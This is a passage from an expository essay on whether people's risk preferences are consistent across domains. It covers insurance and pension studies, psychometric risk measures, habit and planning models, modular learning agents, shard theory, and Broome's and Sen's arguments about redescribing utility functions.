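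Two of these economists and another colleague later studied a larger sample of 4,170 American households that bought car and home insurance from the same company in the same year (Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum, 2016, *Inference under stability of risk preferences*). Each household chose a deductible for collisions, one for other damage to the car and one for the home. For 3,629 of the households, some level of risk aversion and some set of claim probabilities could explain all three choices. About two in five of these households, or roughly a third of the whole sample, fitted expected utility with accurate probabilities.

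Four in five of the 3,629 households fitted a different model, in which a household cares only about the average amount of money it will have but replaces the true probabilities with distorted ones. The model requires only that a more likely event keep a higher distorted probability. The estimates suggest that households greatly overweight small probabilities. A looser model will always fit more choices, but this one also did better on a measure that adjusts for looseness.

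The choices cannot show whether households overestimate the chance of an accident, or judge it correctly but give it extra weight. Only the overestimate is compatible with maximising expected utility. In both cases, one way of treating probabilities fits all three of a household's choices, so some households that seem to have different levels of risk aversion for cars and homes may be applying a single rule to both.

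### Five kinds of insurance and a pension

Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012), in *How General Are Risk Preferences?*, mainly used ranks. They studied 12,752 employees of Alcoa, an American aluminium company that introduced new benefits in 2004. Each employee chose a level of cover for health care, prescription drugs, dental care, short-term disability and long-term disability, and decided how to invest the contributions to a 401(k), an American pension account. Within each kind of insurance, the options differed almost entirely in how much of a loss the employee would bear. For the pension, Einav and colleagues measured caution by the share of contributions put into the two safest funds.

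A rank correlation is 1 if two choices put people in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Choices compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Short-term and long-term disability | 0.59 |
| Health and prescription drugs | 0.40 |
| Prescription drugs and dental | 0.28 |
| Health and short-term disability | 0.23 |
| Dental and long-term disability | 0.17 |
| Pension and each kind of insurance | 0.03 to 0.06 |

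The average correlation for the ten pairs of insurance choices is only 0.27, but it could be this low even if every employee had a fixed level of risk aversion. Suppose 100 people choose between full and partial cover for two risks. The first policy is priced so that only the least cautious person takes partial cover, and the second so that only the most cautious person takes full cover. The correlation between the two choices is then about 0.01, even though each person's preferences are the same both times.

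Einav and colleagues therefore looked for benchmarks for the correlations. An employee's other five choices explained about 23% of the variation in health cover, while age, sex, wages and other personal characteristics explained about 4%. They also compared the health plans that the same employees chose in 2003 and 2004, before and after the company redesigned the plans. The correlation between the two years' choices was only 0.20, about the same as the correlation between health and dental cover.

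The same pattern appears in how often employees chose the fullest cover. For each kind of insurance, between 52% and 70% of them did. If their five insurance choices had been unrelated, about 11% would have chosen the fullest cover every time, but about 26% did. Pension choices hardly add to this pattern. About 17% of employees put all their contributions into the safest funds. If that choice had been unrelated to their insurance choices, about 4% would have made the safest choice in all six cases, and 5% did.

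Einav and colleagues also tested whether a single level of risk aversion could explain all six of an employee's choices. They estimated each employee's risks from coworkers' claims and worked out which levels could explain each choice. A single level fitted all six for only 5.3% of employees according to the paper's text, or 8% according to a table.

They then allowed people to treat each domain differently, as long as everyone did so in the same way. In this version, an employee considers the utility of

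wealth − premium − λ × (costs that the insurance does not cover)

The factor λ is the same for all employees but varies between domains. If λ is 0.5, people choose as if their bills will be half their actual size. With the best values of λ, about 30% of employees had a level of risk aversion that fitted all six choices. Adjusting only the pension's factor raised the share to 28%, which was almost all of the improvement.

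The 30% is less impressive than it looks, because most of it may be employees who took the fullest insurance every time. That choice is consistent with any level of risk aversion above some minimum, and with a suitable factor for the pension, one of those levels can be made to fit almost any investment.

Financial knowledge might make people more consistent. The correlation between health cover and pension investment was 0.08 among the best-paid quarter of employees and 0.03 among the worst-paid quarter, and it was also higher among those who actively managed their pensions. Einav and colleagues suggest that these employees may make fewer mistakes. But in the test of levels, with the adjustments, a single level of risk aversion fitted more of the worst-paid employees (40%) than of the best-paid (21%).

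### Small and large stakes

Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018), in *Different Contexts, Different Risk Preferences?*, compared five insurance choices by the same households. Three were deductibles on property insurance, and two were limits on liability insurance, the most the insurer will pay if the household has to compensate someone else. A deductible usually involves hundreds of dollars, while a liability claim can cost a household most of what it owns. Households that took more risk than others in one choice tended to do so in choices with stakes of the same magnitude, but not in choices with very different stakes. Differences in wealth and access to credit did not seem to account for this.

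The formula for risk aversion suggests why choices about small stakes might be a poor guide to choices about large ones. In the invented example, the household's choice of a home deductible implied an r of at least 0.00158. A household with that r would also refuse a fifty-fifty bet to lose $440 or win a billion dollars, and few people are that cautious. Justin Sydnor argued in 2010 that real choices of home deductibles likewise imply implausibly high risk aversion. So people probably pay for low deductibles for different reasons than those that guide their choices about very large sums.

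A change in ranks alone does not rule out a single utility function for each person. One person's function could curve sharply over small losses and then straighten out, while her neighbour's did the reverse, so the two would swap ranks as the stakes grew. But to explain low deductibles, the sharp curve would have to be close to the person's current wealth and move with it as she became richer or poorer.

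Einav and colleagues calculated that, for Alcoa employees, moving from the safest to the riskiest option involved broadly similar amounts of money in all six domains. The size of the stakes therefore does not explain why the employees' pension choices differed from their insurance choices.

### Questionnaires and gambling tasks

Psychologists have compared many more measures, though usually with smaller stakes. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, took 39 measures of risk-taking from 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin. Nine came from behavioural tasks, most of which paid real money. In one, people pumped up a simulated balloon that could burst, and the number of pumps measured their willingness to take risks. Another 22 came from questionnaires about how willing people were to take risks in areas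 such as health, work and leisure. The remaining eight recorded how often people did risky things, such as smoking or gambling.

*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data from long-running surveys, covering 358 measures and 579,114 people, to see how general such results are. The average correlations in the two studies were as follows:

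| Measures compared | Frey and colleagues | Bagaïni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Two questionnaires | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Two reports of risky habits | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Two tasks | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| A task and a questionnaire | 0.06 | About 0.1 or less |

Frey and colleagues also ranked all 1,507 participants on each measure and averaged each person's ranks. For the tasks, these averages were spread out only slightly more than if the ranks had been random. If the same people had been bold in every task, some averages would have been very high and others very low.

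*The risk elicitation puzzle* (Pedroni, Frey and colleagues, 2017) looked more closely at six of the tasks that paid money and found that people's level of risk preference was not consistent across them. Anyone who uses such tasks interchangeably relies on procedural invariance, but the tasks are not strictly equivalent ways of measuring a preference. Some describe the odds and others let people discover them, which affects choices even between the same gambles.

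The questionnaire results were more consistent. Frey and colleagues used factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities that could explain why many measures vary together. They found a general factor of risk preference, comparable to the general factor of intelligence, and seven narrower factors for areas such as health and investment. Together these explained 31% of the variation in the 39 measures, and the general factor accounted for 61% of that, or about 19% of the total. The general factor appeared in the questionnaires and the reports of risky habits but hardly at all in the tasks. It was also stable over time. When 109 of the participants repeated the measures six months later, their scores on it had a correlation of 0.85 with their earlier scores.

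This stability may partly reflect people's fixed opinions of themselves. Someone who thinks of herself as adventurous can say so in every questionnaire, whatever she does with money. Frey and colleagues reply that people probably answer by recalling real episodes in their lives, and that the factor extends to habits such as smoking, but people reported those habits themselves too. A more recent study, *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency*, separately measured people's attraction to risk in general and to risks in six areas of life. The general preference was a disappointing predictor of how often people took risks.

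Many of these correlations also have little bearing on whether people have one utility function. A non-smoker who likes lotteries could have a single utility function that assigns a very low number to lung disease and values money in a way that makes gambling attractive. Comparisons between choices that involve only money are more informative.

Jaspersen, Ragin and Sydnor made such a comparison in an experiment with 1,730 people, reported in *Predicting Insurance Demand from Risk Attitudes*. They measured several attitudes to risk, including utility curvature and probability weighting, and put the results into 17 standard models of choice. Each person also made 12 insurance choices at different prices and loss probabilities. These choices were fairly coherent with one another and somewhat correlated with the measured attitudes, but all 17 models predicted them poorly, often worse than random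 guesses. This pattern resembles cross-context incoherence, but it could also mean that the tasks measured attitudes badly or that all 17 models are wrong.

### How much is measurement error?

If a person gives a different answer every time she takes the same test, her answers cannot correlate well with anything else. Psychologists call the correlation between two sittings of the same test its reliability, and use it to correct the correlation between two tests:

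corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

In the study by Frey and colleagues, the average reliability over six months was 0.46 for the tasks and 0.68 for the questionnaires. Correcting the average correlations for this unreliability raises them from 0.08 to roughly 0.17 between two tasks, and from 0.06 to roughly 0.11 between a task and a questionnaire. When Frey and colleagues corrected each pair of measures separately, the correlations rose substantially, but the gap between tasks and questionnaires remained. They warn that the correction can greatly exaggerate correlations between unreliable measures.

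The larger collection of surveys suggests that error has a greater effect on tasks. Its estimated reliability was 0.25 for tasks, compared with 0.61 for questionnaires. With a reliability of 0.25, the formula raises the correlation between two tasks from 0.20 to 0.8. This is probably too high, because many of the tasks were similar financial gambles and a person who does two of them in one sitting may be in the same mood for both. Still, if the estimate is roughly right, much of the apparent disagreement among tasks is noise. The correlation between a task and a questionnaire would rise to only about 0.26.

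Bagaïni and colleagues think that error is not the main reason the measures disagree, because reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in correlations between pairs of measures. This is weak evidence on its own, because if every task were equally noisy, noise would lower all their correlations without explaining why some were lower than others. But reliability did vary a lot among some measures, from 0.18 for reports of unethical behaviour to 0.91 for smoking. If noise were the main reason for disagreement, the more reliable measures should have agreed noticeably better.

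Error may also explain much of the inconsistency among the Alcoa employees' insurance choices. Their health cover in 2003 correlated only 0.20 with their health cover in 2004, partly because the plans had changed. If every insurance choice were that unreliable, correcting for error would raise the average correlation between different kinds of insurance above 1, which is impossible. The correction is clearly too strong here, but it shows that different attitudes to risk need not account for much of the inconsistency. Error is less able to explain the pension choices. Even if they were equally unreliable, their correlation of 0.06 with health cover would rise only to about 0.3.

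### Beliefs, defaults and sales

Beliefs about risk can make people's choices look less consistent or more consistent across domains. A healthy employee with bad teeth might buy little health cover and a lot of dental cover, even if equally risk-averse about both. But someone who expects to be ill might buy more health, drug and disability cover, and so appear cautious in general. Einav and colleagues adjusted for both employees' predicted claims and their actual later claims. The average correlation across all six domains fell only slightly, from 0.19 to 0.16 by one method and from 0.26 to 0.23 by another. The small correlation between pension investment and disability cover disappeared.

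In the test of levels, the best values of λ were about 0.5 for health and prescription drugs and 1.5 for dental care. Employees chose as if they expected half of their medical costs and 1.5 times their dental costs. They might have held such beliefs, or they might have found dental bills more annoying, and these adjustments do not show which. Beliefs about investment returns, which depend partly on the returns people have lived through, could also make pension choices differ from insurance choices.

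Defaults, the options that people get if they do nothing, had little effect on the correlations. When Einav and colleagues left out the roughly 11% of Alcoa employees who had the default in every kind of insurance, the average correlation rose by no more than 0.02. Most employees did not have to revisit their pension choices in 2004, so these might have been older than their insurance choices. But among new employees, who had made all six choices recently, the correlation between pension investment and health cover was even lower.

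Sales practices could account for some of the difference between households' car and home insurance choices, because a household may follow an agent's advice about one policy and not the other. They can't explain the differences at Alcoa, where employees chose all their insurance on the same form and without an agent. If anything, the form may have made employees look more consistent, because someone who ticked the fullest cover in every box would appear to have a stable level of risk aversion.

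### Between one level and none

A single fixed level of risk aversion does not fit most people's choices. It fitted about a third of the households with car and home insurance, even after the researchers allowed for each household's own claim rates, and fewer than one in ten of the Alcoa employees. But people's attitudes to different risks are related. Employees who took more cover than their colleagues for one risk tended to do so for others, and adjusting for health and defaults hardly changed this. Error and differences between the plans could account for most of the remaining inconsistency among similar insurance choices. But the correlations between insurance and investment, or between questionnaires and gambling tasks, remain low after every correction researchers have tried.

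Local learning might produce this pattern if people applied a rule learned from one risk to others that seemed similar. *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* suggests that a model of learning may help explain how measures of risk preference can correlate weakly and still share a general factor. However, none of the insurance studies recorded what people had learned or where. The Alcoa employees can have learned very little about long-term disability from their own losses, because only about one in 500 made a claim in a year. Yet their choices of short-term and long-term disability cover agreed more closely than any other pair. They probably didn't learn a separate rule for each from experience, and may just have treated two similar questions on the same form in the same way.

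## Theories that explain choice by several learned systems

Insurance records show what people chose, but not how they chose it. Someone who insures her home fully and her car hardly at all may have two separate rules, or one rule and different beliefs about the two risks. Several theories describe how one brain could contain systems that value the same option differently. One theory separates the systems by how they calculate values, another by the bodily need they serve, and shard theory by the situations in which rewards shaped them. Each theory also has to explain how a creature with several such systems settles on one action.

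### Habits and planning

Suppose a hungry rat learns that pressing a lever drops a food pellet into a tray. The rat could decide whether to press by working through the consequences. Pressing leads to a pellet in the tray, going to the tray leads to eating, and eating is good. Or it could just remember that pressing has turned out well. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) calls the first method tree search and the second caching. They correspond roughly to planning and habit.

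A planner calculates the value of action a in situation s from what it expects to happen next:

Q(s, a) = sum over s′ of T(s, a, s′) × (value of the best action in s′)

Here T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action leads to situation s′. The calculation stops at a final outcome, whose value is what it is worth to the rat now. If a pellet is worth 1 and every step is certain, pressing the lever is worth 1.

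A habit relies on one stored value for each action, which the rat updates much as people update the values of symbols in bandit experiments. Pressing the lever brings no food by itself, so the rat uses the stored value of the next action in place of a payoff. Suppose food is worth 1, the learning rate is 0.5, and both values start at 0. On the first trial, the value of going to the tray rises to 0.5, but the value of pressing stays at 0 because going to the tray still had a value of 0 when the rat pressed. After the second trial, going to the tray has a value of 0.75 and pressing has a value of 0.25. After many trials, both values are close to 1.

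Now suppose an experimenter makes the rat ill after it eats the pellets, so that they are worth 0. A planner with this information immediately calculates that pressing is worth 0 too. The stored value of pressing stays close to 1 until the rat presses again and experiences the result. The two methods therefore assign different values to pressing, although both serve the goal of getting food worth eating.

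Psychologists have used this difference to find out which method rats use. They train rats to press a lever for food, then lower the food's value by making the rats ill or overfeeding them. They then test the rats without delivering any food, so that the rats can't learn its new value during the test. Moderately trained rats press much less than rats whose food has kept its value, while extensively trained rats press about as often as rats whose food has kept its value. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, researchers have replicated this finding many times.

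Daw and colleagues describe two exceptions. Extensively trained rats still respond to the loss of value if they have learned two actions that produce two different foods. They also go to the tray less often, even when they press the lever as much as before. The evidence for this second exception is weaker, but if it is real, a rat will keep working for food that it is less willing to collect. This inconsistency arises within a single box, so it does not require separate learning contexts.

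Brain damage provides further evidence for two systems. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, still press less for food that has lost its value, even after extensive training. Damage to part of the prefrontal cortex makes rats keep pressing for such food after only moderate training. Each system can apparently control behavior when the other is disabled.

In the theory of Daw and colleagues, the brain uses whichever estimate is less uncertain. Planning makes better use of limited experience, because a single discovery about the tray immediately changes the value of pressing the lever. But each step of planning also adds some error. Stored values take longer to learn but require no such calculation. With invented figures for the uncertainty about pressing the lever, the comparison might look like this:

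| | Uncertainty after 20 trials | Uncertainty after 200 trials | Value of pressing once the food is worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.020 | 0.012 | 0 |
| Habit | 0.035 | 0.009 | 1 |

After 20 trials the rat would plan and stop pressing the lever, but after 200 it would rely on habit and keep pressing. Learning two actions for two foods favours planning because the rat has less experience of each. Planning is also more likely for going to the tray, which takes one less step to calculate than pressing the lever. Daw and colleagues reproduced all of these results in simulations meant to match the general pattern, not the exact rates of pressing. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off* also reproduces the effect of extra training, but with a rule that weighs the accuracy of planning against the time it takes. The effect of training therefore doesn't show that the brain compares uncertainties.

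Daw and colleagues think that both systems are "pursuing identical rational ends" and that each is useful where it is more accurate, whereas some economists describe impulsive or emotional systems as interfering with a rational one. On Daw and colleagues' view, a rat that keeps pressing for food that has become worthless to it has a single goal but is relying on an outdated estimate of the value of pressing.

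Dayan's later work adds a third system, made up of innate responses such as approaching food and withdrawing from danger. Animals make these responses even when doing so doesn't benefit them. In an experiment that Hershberger reported in 1986, food moved away when an animal approached it and became easier to reach when the animal retreated, but the animals could not stop approaching it. An animal may learn which signals predict food, but its tendency to approach them does not come from feedback on its own choices.

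### How cleanly people divide

People do not fit this division as neatly as rats. In an experiment by Tricomi and colleagues, people pressed keys to earn two snacks and then ate one of them until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack afterwards, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing. The result matched those from rats, but three later groups failed to replicate it. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018), from one of these groups, reports five failed attempts to produce habits in people.

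Most participants in the other two groups' studies kept pressing for the unwanted snack after only one day of training, so those groups concluded that the task creates habits very quickly. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many participants still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later, so they used money instead. Their 107 students learned to earn two rewards, one of which later became a loss. Training for three days instead of one did not make the students less sensitive to this change.

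Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also sorted the students by how much they had adjusted. The group that adjusted strongly included 40 of the 52 students with three days of training but only 31 of the 55 with one day, the opposite of what the theory of habits predicts. The less students disliked the losing reward, the less they tended to adjust (a correlation of 0.32). In the data from the two earlier groups, people also adjusted less if eating the snack had done little to reduce its appeal, although the evidence in one data set was weak (p = 0.045).

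Much of what looked like habit in these experiments may therefore have been deliberate. There is still evidence that people form habits. When they have to respond very quickly, they often give an old, well-practised response, even though the same people respond correctly when they have more time. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* also reports producing habits with a new task. People probably form habits but can usually override them when they have time to think. If so, such habits probably explain little of the inconsistency in insurance choices, which people can take their time over.

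Planning and habit may also combine in a single decision. Daw and colleagues point out that a planner can look a few steps ahead and then use a stored value for whatever follows. For example, a shopper might plan her route to a second supermarket in detail but rely on an old impression that it is cheap. An observer could not classify her decision as simply planned or habitual.

### One learner for each need

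An animal needs water, food and warmth, and it often has to neglect one need to satisfy another. Most models of learning combine these needs into a single reward. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) compared such a learner with one made of four modules, each learning from a separate need.

Their simulated agents moved around a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. An agent had an internal level for each resource, which began at 0.5 and had a target of 5. The level rose when the agent stood where that resource was plentiful, and fell by 0.004 with every step. The agent could see its four levels and the resources in the squares around it. It had 30,000 steps to learn, with no resets.

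If dᵢ is the distance between level i and its target, the single learner's reward was the reduction in

D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

The reward for module i was the reduction in dᵢ² alone. Each module was a separate neural network that received the same input as the single learner and estimated the value of moving in each of the four directions. The agent added up the four modules' values for each direction and usually moved in the direction with the highest total. Both kinds of agent had about 1.09 million adjustable connections.

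The single learner did better if it first spent thousands of steps moving largely at random. With almost no random movement, the modular agent kept its levels at least as close to their targets as the best single learners did. Halfway through another test, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one level at 20, a value neither agent had experienced. The modular agent kept the other three levels steady, but the single learner did not clearly recover.

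Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each module's choices helped the others explore. When the agent is short of water, the water module has the most influence and takes the agent to places the food module would not have chosen. The food module learns what is there and may use that information later, when the agent is hungry. A single learner has no similar mechanism to draw it away from a fairly good routine.

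However, the two agents differed in their rewards as well as their structure. Suppose the food level is 4 units from its target, the water level is 1 unit from its target, and the other two levels are on target. Correcting the water level gives the water module a reward of 1² = 1, but gives the single learner only √(4⁴ + 1⁴) − √(4⁴), or about 0.03. The single learner therefore gets almost no reward for meeting a small need while a large one remains.

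The same formula may explain why the single learner did badly when one level was stuck at 20, which is 15 units from the target. If the formula still applied, reducing another shortfall from 4 to 3 would have earned the single learner about 0.4, compared with 7 if all the other levels had been on target. Some of the modular agent's advantage may therefore come from the reward formula. To test this, researchers could train a single learner on the plain sum of the four modules' rewards.

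Adding up values can also go wrong. Each module estimates the value of an action on the assumption that the agent will then do whatever is best for that module's need. Suppose an animal can visit either a berry bush or a pool before dark, but not both. With invented numbers, the modules might value its options as follows:

| Action | Food module | Water module | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the bush | 10 | 0 | 10 |
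| Go to the pool | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 9 | 9 | 18 |

Both modules give waiting a high value because each calculates that value as if the animal will go to the module's preferred place a moment later. After waiting, the animal faces the same totals again, so it could keep waiting and get neither food nor water. In the 2022 simulations, rewards lost half their value with each step of delay. That would reduce the total for waiting to 10, no higher than for the other two actions. But a learner that discounted delayed rewards less would need a better way of combining the values. Dulberg and colleagues suggest adding another learner to adjust the influence of each module.

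A longer version of the study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), compared the two kinds of agent in a variety of environments and again found that those with modules did much better. A review, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), summarises the modular agents as more efficient in complex environments. These studies used simulated agents, so they show that modules can be useful but don't establish whether brains have them.

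*Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* applies modular learning to people, partly because a standard learner would have to track too many objects at once in a natural setting. A modular model may therefore be easier to compute even if the brain is organised differently.

An agent with modules would make state-dependent choices, like the foraging animals whose preferences changed with hunger. It would go to food when hungry and to water when thirsty. This behavior is sensible and does not require separate learning contexts, since all four modules in the simulations learned in the same place at the same time.

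### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published the shard theory of human values online in September 2022. They hoped that knowing how people come to care about things would help researchers give AI systems values compatible with human ones, but the theory itself is about people. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner worked, describes values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making". Pope and Turner call these influences shards. The theory makes three assumptions about the brain:

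1. Learning determines most of the detailed connections in the cortex, although genes may determine its overall layout.
2. The brain constantly predicts what it will sense and think next, and builds a model of the world by correcting its errors.
3. Inborn circuits produce rewards, which strengthen the thoughts that led to them and make those thoughts more likely in similar situations.

Pope and Turner illustrate the theory with a baby who has an inborn circuit that produces a reward when she tastes sugar while hungry. At first she drinks juice only when a pouch happens to be within reach. The reward strengthens a simple rule of reaching for a pouch when she sees one in front of her.

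Later she has a rough model of the room and knows there is a pouch behind her. One day she happens to turn around, sees it, and drinks. The reward now strengthens turning around as well as reaching, but mainly for situations where she believes there is juice behind her. As she learns to predict the results of her movements, rewards also strengthen simple planning. Her juice shard is the collection of all these influences, from the first reflex to the later plans.

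The baby comes to want juice rather than the reward itself, because the reward strengthened the thoughts that preceded it, and those were about pouches and drinking. Pope and Turner use this to explain why most people would not want a wire in the brain that stimulated their reward circuits directly. A person who cares about juice can predict that she would drink less of it with the wire.

According to the theory, a shard has most influence in situations like those that formed it. Most people would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few give the same amount to save a child far away. Pope and Turner's explanation is that people have mostly learned to help children face to face, where they could see the child smile. They also mention people who avoid the sweets aisle in a supermarket. A person may do this because she knows that seeing sweets will make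 one of her shards more active. Someone with one fixed set of preferences would have no reason to avoid the aisle, because she could walk through it and buy only what she wanted.

These explanations concern behaviour that people already knew about, so they are weak evidence for the theory. Pope and Turner try to show that the theory cannot explain everything. For example, it would give no reason to believe that tall sunflowers make people timid, because few people have ever been rewarded for being timid near sunflowers. They also acknowledge that an experiment on pigeons seems to contradict their explanation of why people persist with failing projects.

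The theory fits the finding that the child market sellers often failed to use their market methods on school problems, as one would expect if a skill is most active where it has been rewarded. The bandit experiments are harder to explain this way. People carried the values of symbols into new pairs, and made mistakes because those values depended on the old pairs. The theory is about which influences are active, so it does not by itself predict that the values will be distorted.

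### Planning, instruction and inheritance

One objection to shard theory is that it describes only part of how people learn. Rewards can make someone reach for a juice pouch without thinking, but she may stop when she remembers that it belongs to a colleague. Her parents may have taught her to respect other people's lunches, or she may have learned this by watching others or thinking about fairness. She can apply such knowledge in many settings, including ones where nobody has rewarded her for using it. Reflection can also connect experiences from different settings and make a person's choices more coherent.

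Pope and Turner acknowledge that their account leaves out moral reflection, imitation and much of what people absorb from their culture. But it does include planning, as in the example of the sweets aisle, and they expect people to use planning to change which shards are active. The disagreement is therefore largely about how far planning and instruction overcome local learning. Diets often fail, which suggests that planning and instruction do not always succeed.

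Critics also argue that a theory in which people start with a few simple rewards and learn everything else conflicts with evidence from behaviour genetics, which studies how far genetic differences explain differences between people. In 2015, researchers combined the results of 2,748 papers on twins and found that genetic differences accounted for an average of 49% of the variation in 17,804 traits. For political values, they account for about 40%.

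Pope replied that he also expected genes to explain about half of the variation in a typical trait. The theory is about how genes have this effect. For example, one child may inherit a stronger reward for sweet tastes than another, or a brain that learns faster from some kinds of experience, and the two will then develop different values. Inborn rewards also continue throughout life, so genes can still have an influence after childhood. Pope's evidence that these rewards vary includes the domestication of foxes, which he thinks would have been impossible if every fox had the same inborn rewards.

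This is a good reply to the claim that heritable values must be inborn. Mathematical skill seems to be heritable too, but nobody is born knowing algebra. However, the reply makes the theory harder to test, because nobody has listed the inborn rewards, and a theorist with enough freedom to choose them could explain almost any pattern of inheritance. Pope and Turner say that they do not understand how the brain produces a penalty for something as recent as sending an embarrassing text message.

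Rats that lack salt are drawn to signals of extremely salty water, which rats normally avoid. If the water was never rewarding before, past rewards cannot have created this attraction. An inborn response that depends on the animal's condition, as in Dayan's division, explains it more easily.

### From several systems to one action

The three theories can be compared as follows.

| | Habits and planning | One learner for each need | Shard theory |
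|---|---|---|---|
| What separates the systems | How they calculate values | Which need they serve | Where rewards shaped them |
| How they produce one action | The brain uses the less uncertain estimate | The agent adds up the modules' values | Active shards compete to influence a plan |
| When they conflict | An outcome has changed in value | Two needs call for different actions | A situation activates shards with different aims |

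Pope and Turner describe the competition among shards as bidding. A juice shard bids for plans that lead to juice, meaning that it makes the person more likely to carry them out. All of a person's shards share one model of the world, so Pope and Turner do not think of them as small agents inside the head. They give no formula for combining the bids. Neuroscientists have described a similar competition in the lamprey, an eel-like fish. Different parts of its brain specialise in actions such as tracking prey or fleeing, and send signals to the striatum, which selects the strongest. The basal ganglia, the group of brain structures that includes the striatum, normally hold all of these actions back and release only the selected one.

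The method of combination can change what a person does even if the systems themselves stay the same. Suppose someone is both hungry and lonely, and two systems value her options like this:

| Option | Hunger | Loneliness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat a good meal at home | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Eat a worse meal with a friend | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Visit a friend who has no food | 0 | 8 | 8 |

She will eat at home if the strongest signal wins, but with her friend if her brain adds the values. To predict her choice, a theory must therefore specify how the systems combine as well as what each has learned. Neither method produces a cycle in this example, because each gives every option one number. Her choices could become inconsistent if those numbers changed with the setting or the other options available.

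The theories are also partly compatible. A brain could have both habits and plans for each need, and Pope and Turner's simplest shards are close to habits. To distinguish the three theories, an experimenter could train thirsty people to press a key for juice in one room, then change one thing at a time. If the juice became unpleasant and people under time pressure kept pressing, they would probably be acting on a stored value. If they pressed less after drinking water, their current need would be affecting their choice, though a planner would also take that need into account.

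Moving thirsty people to a new room would test shard theory, which predicts that they will press the key less even if it still works. Habits can also depend on the room, so the experimenter would have to tell people that the key still works and give them time to think. If they still pressed less, neither a lack of information nor a simple habit would explain this well.

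## Could one utility function with more inputs describe the same choices?

Someone who presses a key for juice in one room but not in another may have learned to value juice only in the first room. She could also have a single utility function that treats "juice in the first room" and "juice in the second room" as different outcomes. Defenders of the single utility function can explain almost any example of inconsistent choice this way, without disputing what the person did.

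### How to remove a cycle

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome describes a man called Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering because mountains frighten him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks staying at home is cowardly when he could be climbing. These preferences form a cycle, so no utility function on the three options fits them.

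The cycle disappears if each outcome includes what Maurice turned down. The numbers below are one utility function that fits.

| Choice | Outcome he prefers | Outcome he rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Rome or mountains | Rome, having refused the mountains: 2 | Mountains, having refused Rome: 1 |
| Home or Rome | Home, having refused Rome: 2 | Rome, having refused home: 1 |
| Mountains or home | Mountains, having refused home: 2 | Home, having refused the mountains: 1 |

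There are now six outcomes instead of three, and each appears in only one choice, so no choice can contradict another. Staying at home is worth 2 if Maurice has turned down Rome and only 1 if he has turned down the mountains, which seems a fair way to represent his shame.

However, this method would have worked whatever Maurice had preferred. Three pairs of holidays allow eight patterns of choice. A utility function on the holidays themselves can produce six of them, one for each ranking without ties, but not the two cycles. A function on the six outcomes can produce all eight. With five options there are ten pairs and 1,024 patterns. An ordinary utility function can produce only 120 of these, but one whose outcomes include what the person refused can produce them all.

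The same problem arises with any other context. An ordinary utility function for n options needs n values, while one that gives each option a separate value in each of k contexts needs n × k. For ten foods in six settings, that is 60 values instead of 10. We could then watch someone eat in five of the settings and learn nothing about the sixth.

Adding inputs does not always cause this problem. Suppose a person's utility function has one value for each of the ten foods and an eleventh number for how much more she values a calorie with each hour since her last meal. If we know how many calories each food contains, these eleven numbers determine how she ranks the foods at every level of hunger, including levels at which nobody has watched her eat. Her ranking may change after lunch, but only in ways that the function allows.

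### The last apple

Amartya Sen's polite dinner guest leaves the last apple but would take one if there were two. One utility function can also describe these choices if its inputs include whether the apple is the last one.

Sen (1993) concludes in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. The guest's two choices would still be inconsistent if he cared only about eating fruit, because they would conflict with that aim.

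The rule about manners needs just one extra number, the guest's dislike of taking the last item, and it also makes predictions about pears and slices of cake. The explanation gains support if he takes the last apple when he is alone in his own kitchen. If he leaves it there too, an observer should look for another reason rather than add "last apple in an empty kitchen" to the list of outcomes.

### Which differences may count?

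Broome proposed limiting redescription by counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If it is rational for Maurice to care about cowardice, staying at home after refusing the mountains is a separate outcome, and his preferences contain no cycle. If it is not, staying at home is the same outcome whether or not he refused the mountains, and his preferences are intransitive. For Broome, transitivity rules out particular preferences only when combined with a view of which differences a rational person may care about.

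The restriction works well for judging whether Maurice is rational, though people will disagree about cowardice. It works less well for predicting what he will do. Suppose a superstitious traveller always refuses hotel room 13. Broome might deny that the room number is a rational ground for preference, but a psychologist predicting the traveller's choices should include it. For prediction, whether an input is a rational ground for preference matters less than whether an observer can measure it and whether it affects choices in a limited way.

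### Hungry birds and learned symbols

The model of the bird in winter meets both standards. The extra inputs are the bird's reserves and the sites where it can feed the next day. Both affect its chance of survival, so an animal that aims to survive has reason to consider them. They also leave little freedom to adjust the model to fit the observed choices, because once an observer knows the danger and the chance of food at each site, the model gives the best choice for every level of reserves.

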